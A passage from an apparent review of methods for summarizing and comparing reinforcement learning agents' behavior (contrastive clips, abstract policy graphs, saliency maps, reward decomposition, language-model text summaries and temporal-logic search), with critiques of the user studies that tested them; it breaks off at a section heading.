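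The researchers analyzed answers from 51 people. Complete trees led to significantly faster answers when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. Contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, although participants answered 92 percent of questions correctly when the contrastive tree was the smaller one, compared with 84 percent for complete trees. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort. Viewers of DISAGREEMENTS see both agents, so they don't have this burden, and the study doesn't contradict the Frogger result. But it suggests that a contrast that helps people choose between agents may not help them predict what either will do.

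*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes an earlier method that compares an agent's policy with an alternative by the outcomes each is expected to produce. The 82 participants in a study preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The study did not measure how well they understood the agent.

DISAGREEMENTS also has limits in how it finds and scores examples. It rescales both agents' values to between 0 and 1, but a single extreme value can distort the comparison. For Robot A, the corridor has a rescaled value of 1 and the top of the stairs 0.84, a difference of 0.16. If Robot B had learned from a much larger collision penalty and its lowest value was −100, the same two states would differ by only 0.03. Robot A's values would then count about six times as much as Robot B's in deciding whether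 a path ended well.

The leader can also put the disagreer in situations it would never reach on its own. Suppose Robot A regularly drives through a narrow aisle that Robot B always avoids. When Robot A leads, the program may hand control to Robot B in the middle of the aisle, where Robot B has little experience and drives badly. The clip would make Robot B look incompetent, although its usual policy of avoiding the aisle is safe. Swapping the roles adds clips from Robot B's own routes but does not remove this one.

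### Comparing more than two agents

Amitai and Amir left comparisons of more than two agents to future work. Comparing every pair becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, and with ten clips per pair, a viewer would have to watch 660 clips.

Large sets of agents are common in *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, where an agent has separate rewards for several objectives, such as speed and safety. Training produces a set of policies that balance the objectives differently. The user normally sees only each policy's average reward on each objective, so two policies that behave quite differently may look the same.

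Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group such policies so that a user needs to watch only a few. They describe each policy by its average rewards and its five most important states, found with HIGHLIGHTS. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for groups of policies that are similar in both respects. It produces several groupings, some based more on rewards and others more on behavior. The user can watch the clips of the most central policy in each group.

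In a highway simulation with 12 policies, agreement between groups based only on rewards and groups based only on behavior was mostly little better than chance. The clips showed differences that were not visible in the rewards. For example, three fast policies earned similar rewards, but one kept much farther behind the car in front. The researchers watched the clips themselves and did not test the method on other users.

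This method's description of behavior includes the important states but not the actions the agent took in them. Its descriptions of robots A and B would therefore look alike, for the same reason that their separate summaries did. The method also needs action values, which some agents don't have.

Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, avoid both problems. They record 50 trajectories from each policy, including the actions, and train a neural network to represent similar trajectories by similar lists of numbers. They then average each policy's lists to describe its behavior. Their program sorts the policies by reward and compares each one with the next. For 160 policies, this takes 159 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 12,720. The program flags neighbors whose rewards are close but whose behavior is very different, and a person then watches five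 episodes of each policy.

They tested the method on 160 policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Overall, policies with similar rewards also behaved similarly, but the program still flagged some pairs that behaved differently. In one pair, one policy consistently lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stayed more upright and moved smoothly. In a set of 80 policies for a simulated running robot, the two policies they picked out for inspection were hard to tell apart by eye. The distances between policies were also much smaller in that set, so a user has to consider the size of a difference as well as its rank.

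The program chooses which policies to compare, but not which moments to show. If two policies differ only in rare states, five ordinary episodes could easily include none of those states. A user could run DISAGREEMENTS on the flagged pairs to find them, but only if the agents have action values for ranking the states. Mone and colleagues stress that their program can't determine whether a difference matters, because that depends on what the user cares about.

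In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose that users define the behavior they care about as a *behavior measure*, a function that gives each policy a number. The manager could measure how often a robot drives straight through junctions, then compare any number of robots on that measure without watching clips. The proposal is about explaining why such a number is high, and the researchers have not yet implemented a method for doing so. The manager also has to know what to measure, and might first get the idea from a clip of two robots going different ways at a junction.

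## Grouping states into a graph of the whole policy

A summary made of clips leaves out most of the recorded behavior. Another approach sorts all the states in the simulation pool into a few groups and draws the agent's transitions between groups as a graph. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, named this graph an *abstract policy graph*. Milani and colleagues point out that the viewer has to understand only the rule for grouping states and the form of the graph. Saulières counts nine works that approximate a trained policy with a graph, and classifies them with decision trees rather than with summaries.

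### Building the graph

Most methods follow four steps:

1. Describe each recorded state by a list of features, such as whether a person is in the robot's path.
2. Sort the states into groups by some criterion. The states in a group may share an action, have similar values or produce similar activity in the agent's neural network.
3. Count the transitions. The probability of moving from one group to another is the number of recorded steps between them, divided by all the steps that start in the first group.
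4. Label each group so that a person can recognize it.

The four kinds of state the warehouse robot encounters form natural groups. The transition probabilities below are invented, but they are consistent with the share of time the robot spends in each kind of state.

| Group and action | Share of steps | To corridor | To junction | To person | To stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: forward | 70% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
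| Junction: turn | 20% | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Person in path: stop | 8% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top of stairs: turn | 2% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a graph, this would be four circles joined by arrows. Unlike clips, the graph can show that the robot reaches a corridor one step after every visit to the stairs, and that an encounter with a person lasts two steps on average, because each step has an even chance of ending it. It can also show how rare the stairs are. Every step in the pool contributes to these numbers, although situations missing from the pool are also missing from the graph. But the viewer never sees the robot stop, so they can't judge how close it gets to the person.

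### Errors caused by grouping

Suppose the program is limited to three groups and merges people and stairs into one called "hazard ahead". The robot stops in 80 percent of the steps in this group and turns in the other 20 percent. Its policy is deterministic, but a reader might conclude that it turns to avoid one person in five.

Grouping can also add routes to the graph that the robot never takes. Suppose a robot in another building serves a food store and a chemical store, which share a corridor. On half of its runs, it drives from the food store along the corridor and back. On the other half, it does the same from the chemical store. A graph with three nodes shows both stores leading to the corridor, and the corridor leading to each store with probability 0.5.

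| Route | Share of real runs | Share implied by the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Food store, corridor, food store | 50% | 25% |
| Food store, corridor, chemical store | 0% | 25% |
| Chemical store, corridor, chemical store | 50% | 25% |
| Chemical store, corridor, food store | 0% | 25% |

A manager worried about contamination would be alarmed for no reason. The error comes from the *Markov assumption* that the next group depends only on the current one. Here it also depends on where the robot came from. Splitting the corridor into two nodes, one for each store, would remove the false routes.

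Adding more groups doesn't help if the features leave out the relevant difference. If the features didn't distinguish the top of the stairs from an open corridor, the graph would show the robot turning in 2 of every 72 steps in the combined group, which looks like noise.

### Grouping by a network's internal activity

The agent's own neural network can supply the features. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied networks that play Atari games by estimating action values from screen images. Similar images can require different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver refills the air supply, but surfacing without one costs a life. Grouping states by their images would probably put these two situations together.

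Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer, 512 numbers for each of 120,000 game states. They reduced these to 50 numbers per state and then used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map. They colored the map by features such as the player's position, identified clusters by hand and worked out what the agent did in each one.

Zahavy and colleagues also developed an automatic version. Standard clustering programs assume that data points are independent, but consecutive frames of a game are not. They therefore assigned each state to the group whose center was closest to the whole stretch of trajectory around it, which tends to keep neighboring moments in the same group. Their graph has arrows only between different groups, each labeled with the average time the agent takes to make the move. For the warehouse robot, it would show that a stay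 in a corridor lasts 3.8 steps on average and leads to a junction 77 percent of the time, a person 15 percent and the stairs 8 percent.

Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the choice of features. Their groups need not satisfy the Markov assumption, and they list grouping as one reason that a nearly deterministic agent can look random in the graph. In related work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016) uses other features, describing each state by its two coordinates on the t-SNE map and the agent's estimate of the state's value. Including the value can separate states that are close together on the map but differ in how well the agent expects to do.

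### Grouping by action and feature importance

Topin and Veloso's program starts by putting all the states in which the agent takes the same action into one group. It can use recordings from training, because it discards every step where the finished policy would act differently. It then splits the groups by yes-or-no features. The importance of a feature within a group is

(V₀ − V₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

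Here V₁ is the average value of the states with the feature and p₁ is their share of the group, while V₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for the states without it. The program makes the split with the largest absolute importance and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold ε. The reasoning is that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures.

The warehouse robot turns both at junctions and at the stairs, so these states start in the same group. Junctions have a value of 8.0 and make up 10 of every 11 steps in the group, while the stairs have a value of 6.0 and make up the rest. The importance of the feature "edge ahead" is 2.0 × √(10/11 × 1/11), or 0.57. Topin and Veloso suggest setting ε to the smallest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, which is 0.1 for this robot, so the program would give the stairs their own group. But if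 the stairs made up only one in 1,000 of the turning steps, the importance would fall to 0.06, below ε, and they would stay in the same group as the junctions. The method can therefore miss the kind of rare state that an importance score is meant to find.

Each group starts from a single action, so all the recorded states in a group share the same action. The method requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The splits also define each group exactly. In a simulated factory, where an agent makes an item from components that may need other components, one group contained every state in which the agent held components 2 and 3. The agent always made item 1 in those states, which matched the recipe.

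Topin and Veloso tested the method on versions of this factory with between 32 and about a billion states. Each extra possible item doubled the number of states, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. When making an item always had the same effect on the components, the graph predicted the agent's later actions without error. When chance decided which components the agent used up, predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went. Topin and Veloso attribute this to averaging the transition probabilities over all the states in a group. Their study of whether people could use the graphs was still under way.

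*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead groups states by the paths the agent is likely to take between them, and marks *strategic states*, which serve as intermediate goals. The paper argues that this is more intuitive than grouping by action. For the warehouse robot, this method might group a corridor with the junction at its end, because the robot usually passes from one to the other, even though it acts differently in each.

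### Labels and the CAPS user study

A graph with unlabeled nodes shows how many groups there are and how they connect, but not what they contain. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having users write short descriptions that can be true or false of a state, such as "the car is moving fast". The program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behavior, including the agent's action and the value of each state. It then grows a decision tree that separates the recorded data from artificial points scattered evenly among them, so that dense regions of real data become groups.

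A taller tree produces more groups. The program chooses the height that gives the lowest total of three quantities:

- the error in each group's value when the program estimates it from the groups that follow
- the average entropy of the agent's actions within a group
- a penalty α for each group

The entropy term penalizes groups with mixed actions. In the "hazard ahead" group, where the warehouse robot stops 80 percent of the time and turns 20 percent, the entropy is 0.50. The average over three groups is then 0.17, compared with zero for four separate groups. If the value errors were equal, the program would merge people and stairs only if α were above 0.17. Each group counts equally in this average, however rarely the agent visits it.

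To label a group, the program keeps the descriptions that are true of more than a certain share of the group's states. It joins them with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or". With a cutoff of one half, the merged group's label would mention the person but not the stairs.

McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. Each worker saw one frame and tried to find the matching node in a graph. They were then told the correct node and asked to predict the car's next action. A control group predicted the action without a graph.

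| Graph shown | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract reports that people interpreted the policy correctly 80 percent of the time with CAPS, compared with 10 percent for the next best method. Those figures cover only the 20 workers in each group who took the longest. Across all responses, the figures are 70 and 16 percent, still a large and statistically significant difference.

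But the study doesn't show that CAPS forms better groups. Only the CAPS graph had text labels, and a worker who can't tell what the nodes stand for has little chance of finding the right one. A fair test of the grouping would have put the same kind of labels on all three graphs. McCalmon and colleagues also chose the three frames by hand from a single run of one task. In a separate test, they measured how often each graph gave the action the agent took, and CAPS matched or beat the other two methods in every environment except one simple grid.

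*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) labeled each node with the expected time to finish the task and the probability of failing. Students used these graphs to explore what would happen if the agent acted differently. In Mountain Car, 21 of 44 participants became more confident that they understood the agent, and eight became less confident. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the added numbers from that of spending more time with the graph.

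### Choosing groups that separate agents

The methods so far describe one policy. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, choose groups that make the differences between several policies as visible as possible. Their program looks for groups that would help someone who saw a single transition guess which agent had made it. It measures this with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

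JSD = H(Σ ρᵢ Jᵢ) − Σ ρᵢ H(Jᵢ)

Jᵢ lists the share of agent i's steps that make each possible transition between groups, ρᵢ is the weight given to that agent, and H is entropy. The divergence is zero if all agents have the same shares.

Suppose Robot A always turns from junctions into a side aisle, while Robot B continues along the main corridor, and each robot spends a fifth of its steps leaving junctions. These transitions add 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, to the divergence if the aisle and the corridor belong to different groups, but nothing if they belong to the same group, because the transitions then look identical.

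The program starts with all states in one group. It repeatedly cuts a group in two at some value of one feature, choosing the cut that raises the divergence most, and stops when no cut raises it by more than a penalty α. If robots A and B meet people and stairs equally often and respond in the same way, separating the two hazards does not raise the divergence, so the program leaves them together. Like a DISAGREEMENTS summary, the graph therefore omits behavior that both agents share.

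Bewley and colleagues used the method to compare stages in the training of one agent. The program divided the states of an agent that learned to cross a maze over 750 episodes into 12 groups, and its training into ten periods. Two of the first three cuts fell exactly along the maze's two walls, which the agent had to learn to get past. In a simulated moon landing, the craft acted at random for 250 episodes before it began to learn. The program correctly placed every boundary between periods in the learning phase, since nothing changed before then.

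It also picks, for each period, the recorded episode that best fits that period's transition probabilities. This gives the viewer a clip of typical behavior alongside the graph, whereas selecting by importance score tends to give extreme moments. Bewley and colleagues interpreted the graphs and episodes themselves and did not report a test with other viewers.

### Diagrams for several agents working together

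A separate graph for each member of a team doesn't show how the members cooperate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. Its method summarizes an episode as a *Hasse diagram*. Each node is a completed task, labeled with the agents that did it, and the arrows show which tasks came before others.

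Suppose one warehouse robot opens a gate and then clears an aisle, another recharges, and the two then lift a pallet together. The diagram has arrows from opening the gate to clearing the aisle, from clearing the aisle to lifting the pallet, and from recharging to lifting the pallet. It doesn't show whether the second robot recharged before or after the first opened the gate, because neither robot's record contains that information.

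For comparison, Boggess and colleagues adapted CAPS to draw a separate graph for each agent. Each graph shows every sequence of tasks the agent completed in 100 episodes. The table gives the number of nodes for the largest version of each task they tried.

| Setting | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in diagram | Nodes in adapted CAPS graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 |
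| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 |
| Opening doors | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 |

The diagrams are smaller mainly because each describes a single episode, while the graphs combine 100. In every setting, a diagram has one node for each task and one for the start, so its size depends only on the number of tasks, however varied the agents' behavior is. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, and showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the graphs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the diagrams compress the whole policy better.

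A study with 20 participants gave more direct evidence that the new summaries are useful. Each participant answered six questions with each method, such as whether a robot could complete a task or whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. They rated the new summaries slightly higher for completeness, but not significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction or trust.

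For each of the three most frequent plans in 100 episodes, participants saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order. They did not see the diagrams, so the study can't show whether people find them easy to read. In the large search-and-rescue setting, where no plan occurred twice, three plans would cover only 3 percent of the episodes.

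## Adding text, saliency maps and queries to the chosen examples

A clip of the warehouse robot turning away from the stairs doesn't show whether it detected the edge or followed a map. Researchers have tried to explain such behavior by highlighting what influenced the agent in each frame or charting the rewards it expects. Others have replaced the clips with a written description or let viewers search the recordings themselves.

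### Highlighting what influenced the agent

A *saliency map* is a colored overlay that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. Huber and colleagues made theirs with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the value of the agent's chosen action and works backward through the network, dividing each neuron's share of that value among the neurons that feed into it. Suppose a neuron's share is 8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activity. A standard rule passes 6 to the first input and 2 to the second. Between convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, Huber and colleagues instead pass all 8 to the first input, so that the final map highlights a smaller area.

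Huber and colleagues tested the saliency maps on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One earned the ordinary game score, another earned points only for eating power pellets, and the third lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without maps. The researchers made ten random summaries and spread them across participants so that one unusually good or bad summary could not decide the result.

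In the first task, participants chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained a point for each relevant object and lost up to a point for each irrelevant one. In the second task, they chose the better player from each pair of agents, as in Amir and Amir's experiments.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
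| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips strongly affected the object score, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also improved the comparisons, but significantly only without maps (p = 0.014). Adding maps didn't significantly improve results in either task, though it came closest with random clips in the comparison task (p = 0.062). Adding maps to random clips also halved the object score, but Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement, so we can't tell from their analysis whether this drop was more than chance.

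Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also saw saliency maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 points versus 1.50, p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agent responded to the area around Pac-Man. The scoring system gave a point for this observation, and the green overlay shows it directly, so the higher scores may mean only that people could read the overlay.

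Most participants made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations in the first task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. Some participants found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because highlighting over many areas suggested to them that it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Among the 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw maps did better at the comparisons than those who did not, but each group had only four or five of these participants.

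These maps also have a technical weakness, which Huber and colleagues found by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to check that the maps changed. The maps did change, but they don't adequately reflect the last layers, where the network turns what it has detected into action values. As a result, they barely distinguish one action from another. A map might show that the edge of the stairs influenced the warehouse robot, but not whether it counted in favor of turning or stopping.

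### Breaking down the expected reward

Septon and colleagues tried a different addition, *reward decomposition*. The agent learns a separate action value for each part of its reward and takes the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c runs over the parts of the reward. For the warehouse robot with a person in its path, the parts might look like this:

| Action | Deliveries | Collisions | Total |
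|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 9.0 | -19.0 | -10.0 |
| Turn | 8.9 | -1.0 | 7.9 |
| Stop | 8.5 | -0.5 | 8.0 |

A clip would show only that the robot stops. The breakdown also shows that the robot predicts it would deliver more by turning, but that a small difference in collision risk outweighs this gain.

Their experiments compared HIGHLIGHTS with random selection and also varied whether participants saw bar charts of these values. After screening, 127 participants remained for the highway simulation and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Participants could answer that an agent valued one reward more than another or that it was indifferent between them.

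Most of the benefit came from the bars. People who saw them beside randomly chosen states answered significantly better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips without them, in both the highway environment (p = 0.017) and Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001). When the bars were shown, choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random made no significant difference overall.

Choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants identified its priorities correctly 55 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS states and bars, and 44 percent with random states and bars. With clips alone, they were right 26 percent of the time for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18 percent for random ones. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so the clips alone may have misled people.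 One Ms. Pac-Man agent valued eating ghosts only slightly more than eating ordinary pellets. Even the groups that did best on this comparison were right only about 30 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

The task also favored the bars, because participants had to judge which reward the agent valued more, and the bars show almost exactly that. In Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues worked out the correct answers partly by examining the agents' action values, the same numbers that the bars display. The study doesn't show whether the bars would help someone predict what an agent will do next.

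The study by Septon and colleagues does not show that reward bars are better than saliency maps in general. They displayed the bars beside still images because the earlier study suggested that people struggle to follow extra information in a video, so they changed both the kind of information and the way people viewed it. The bars also require an agent that has learned a separate value for each part of the reward. A designer whose finished agent produces only totals would have to retrain it or estimate the parts in some other way.

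### Replacing the clips with a written summary

Even with saliency maps or bars, the viewer has to work out the general pattern from a few examples. Clips also work only when the agent's behavior can be shown visually. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries as useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants.

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, had a large language model describe the agent's behavior in words. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, presented an extended version. It works as follows:

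1. The program records the agent, usually for 50 episodes.
2. A set of hand-written rules turns each observation and action into text. For example, a caption might describe the agent as facing a locked door with a key to its left.
3. The program puts these captions into a prompt, together with a description of the task and instructions for the summary.
4. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes several candidate summaries. There were ten in the 2025 version.
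5. Another model converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages these lists and picks the candidate whose distance from the average is in the middle of the ranking.

Candidates close to the average tend to be general, while those far from it give more detail about particular situations, so the last step is meant to balance the two. If the captions are too long for the language model, the program splits them into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries. The program did this for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with five recorded episodes per agent.

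The language model receives captions of the whole recording, so no selection rule has to discard most of it. But the summary can only reflect what the captions record. If the warehouse robot's captions gave the distance to a person but not which way the person was moving, the summary could not show that the robot stops only for people walking toward it.

To check the generated summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to act as experts, watching a two-minute video of each agent and writing their own summaries. *Recall* is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the generated summary, with half credit for a partial match. If an expert made four points and the generated summary fully matched two and partly matched one, recall would be 2.5/4, or 0.63. *Precision* is the share of the generated points that the experts accepted.

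In 2025, average recall was 0.814 and average precision 0.819 for six agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In 2026, with two Crafter agents added, the averages were 0.840 and 0.839. Recall was 0.69 for an agent that efficiently fetched a key and unlocked a door, and 0.74 for one that dodged moving obstacles, so Admoni and colleagues' description of both measures as consistently above 0.8 is true only of the averages.

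The experts rejected some claims outright. None of them agreed, for example, with one summary's claim that an agent crossing a room with walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". A reader who had never watched the agent would have no reason to doubt this claim more than the true ones around it. The test may have missed other errors, because experts who had seen two minutes of video could not reliably judge claims about behavior elsewhere in the 50 episodes.

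A study with 192 participants compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see a wide area, one only a small area, and one acted at random. Participants first watched two minutes of an agent's behavior and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight questions, and 75.5 percent preferred it.

Participants then saw either text or video summaries of all three agents and tried to match each summary to one of three short recordings. Both groups did better than chance, and they did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the agent with limited vision, participants who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. People's preference for the text is therefore poor evidence that it helped them understand the agents better.

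Several participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only rewards and captions of observations and actions. It had no access to the agent's action values or network, so it could only guess at the agent's reasons from its behavior, as a viewer would. The 2026 paper cites one agent's short episodes and 93 percent success rate as evidence that it turns toward the nearest key or door. These figures show that the agent usually succeeded, but not that it followed this rule.

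### Letting the viewer search the recordings

A viewer may want to know what the warehouse robot does after meeting a person, but the summary may not include a clip that shows this. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers describe a sequence of events and shows them matching clips from the agent's recordings. The viewer builds a query in an interface, and the program translates it into a restricted form of *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

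For example, a manager might want to see the robot meet a person and reach a corridor without stopping on the way. In this kind of logic, the query could be

person ∧ (¬stop U corridor)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A clip matches if it begins with a person in the robot's path and the robot reaches a corridor without stopping first.

ASQ-IT processes queries with methods from automata theory, the study of simple machines that read a sequence one item at a time. A machine for this query would start whenever a person appeared. It would end that attempt without a match if the robot stopped, report a match if the robot reached a corridor, and otherwise read the next step. If the recording ended first, there would be no match.

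In user studies, Amitai and colleagues found that end users could understand and form such queries, and that the system helped them identify faulty behavior. Searching has a clear advantage for this task, because someone who suspects that the robot swerves around people can look for that behavior, while a selection rule might rank the relevant clips too low to include. But viewers can search only for terms that the program recognizes in the recordings, so if these don't include wet floors, they can't search for clips of the robot driving on them.

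A system can also offer both summaries and queries. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* combines written answers to users' questions with a summary of how a team of agents cooperates. In its user study, the explanations improved people's performance and satisfaction. Huber and colleagues planned a system that would begin with a summary and show saliency maps only on request, to avoid overwhelming viewers with information.

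### Who has to choose, and what can go wrong

The formats differ in who decides what the viewer sees and in how much the viewer has to work out alone.

| Format | Who or what chooses the content | What the viewer has to do | New source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with saliency maps | The selection rule | Work out how the highlighted areas affected the action | Mistaking scattered highlighting for careful play |
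| States with reward bars | The selection rule, with reward categories set by the designer | Compare the expected rewards | Overlooking differences within a category |
| Written summary | The captions and the language model | Decide which claims to believe | Invented patterns and reasons |
| Search | The viewer | Think of useful questions | Missing faults that nobody thinks to look for |

A written summary takes the least effort to use if the viewer simply accepts it, but checking it could mean watching the recordings it was supposed to replace. Searching takes the most effort at the start, because someone new to the warehouse may not know which situations are difficult for a robot. An ordinary summary could give them an idea of where to start.

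The 2025 version of SySLLM suggests pairing each pattern in the text with clips that demonstrate it. This would expose a described pattern that never occurs, but not one that has exceptions. Suppose another warehouse robot stops in 3,900 of the 4,000 recorded steps in which a person is in its path, and drives on in the other 100. If the text describes the robot as always stopping for people, a program looking for demonstrations could take every clip from the 3,900 steps that support the claim. Searching for steps in which the robot did not stop for a person in its path would find the 100 exceptions.

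## What viewers conclude from a summary and how it is tested

A manager who watches two clips of the warehouse robot, each showing it stop for a person, can reasonably conclude that it is careful around people. But the clips don't show which way the robot goes at a junction, how it compares with another robot that stops for people, or where else someone should be ready to take over. The manager may still form an opinion on all of these, and a study that tests only one of those opinions can't show whether the others are right.

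### Four conclusions and their tests

Researchers have tested four main kinds of conclusion. Each test has a shortcut that lets a viewer answer correctly without understanding the policy.

| Conclusion | Usual test | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent performs better | Choose between two agents | Notice one failure in one agent's clips |
| What goal or trait an agent has | Choose from a list, or say which agent shows a trait more | Rule out the alternatives from a single clue |
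| What the agent will do in an unshown state | Predict its action | Expect the most common or most sensible action |
| When a person should take over | Decide whether to take control in a given scene | Take over whenever a scene looks dangerous |

A viewer who chooses the better agent because the other one crashed in a clip may be unable to predict what either would do next. A striking event can also lead viewers to choose the wrong agent. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, viewers who saw only the opening clips of play often described the best agent as risky, and one expected its game to end early because of its turns.

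Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict its next action. A worker may correctly believe that the robot's goal is to deliver quickly without hitting anyone, but not know whether it will stop for a person or turn away, because both serve that goal almost equally well. The worker can still safely leave the robot alone, since both actions avoid the person. On the other hand, someone who correctly predicts an action may not realize that it is a mistake, or that a person could do better.

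In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that studies should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, and compare several ways of measuring this. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but people may guess it, and one action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds. Identifying the goal covers the whole task, but researchers must train a separate agent for each candidate goal. Predicting an intermediate goal, such as the next shelf a robot will visit, falls between the two, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true intermediate goals.

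They also suggest asking which change to a scene would change the agent's action. A manager could be asked whether the robot would still turn away from the stairs if its map didn't show them. To answer correctly, the manager would have to know whether the robot detects the edge or relies on the map.

### Whether viewers took control from the right policy

In their 2018 work on critical states, Huang and colleagues ran two studies of when people trust a policy and when they would take control from it. The first used the video game Pong. The 72 participants looked at six scenes and said which ones made it critical to take a particular action. They agreed that two were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. They then learned something about a policy, rated their trust in it and said whether they would take control in each of the six scenes.

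Participants were divided into six groups that received different information about the policy. One group read only that the policy won 95 percent of the time. The other five each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that was not truly critical, and one showed the policy taking a wrong action.

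Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced trust on all three rating questions (p < 0.0001). Neither a missing critical state nor an unnecessary one significantly reduced it. People who saw sets with these errors took control slightly more often in the two critical scenes, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Even among those who saw the correct set, almost half took control in a critical scene, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones correctly. With an average of 12 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

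The second study tested two trained driving policies. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640 steps. That is only 9 percent more often, but this policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Each of the 60 participants saw either ten critical states from each policy, a minute of each policy driving, or what each policy did in random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine scenes, seven of them critical.

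Viewers of critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). This difference was not significant in either of the other groups. Viewers of critical states also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but those differences were not significant. A study that measured only trust would have missed the effect on decisions to take control.

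This is good evidence that the critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but weaker evidence that people would intervene at the right moments. The main analysis combined all seven critical scenes, and the worse policy failed in only some of them. Someone who vaguely distrusted that policy everywhere would produce the same result as someone who knew where it failed. Viewers of critical states were also less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, which is an improvement in scenes the policy handles well but a mistake in scenes where it fails. Analyzing the two kinds of scene separately would show whether people relied on the policies appropriately. Participants also made these choices from pictures, without the time pressure of a moving car.

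### Confidence and accuracy

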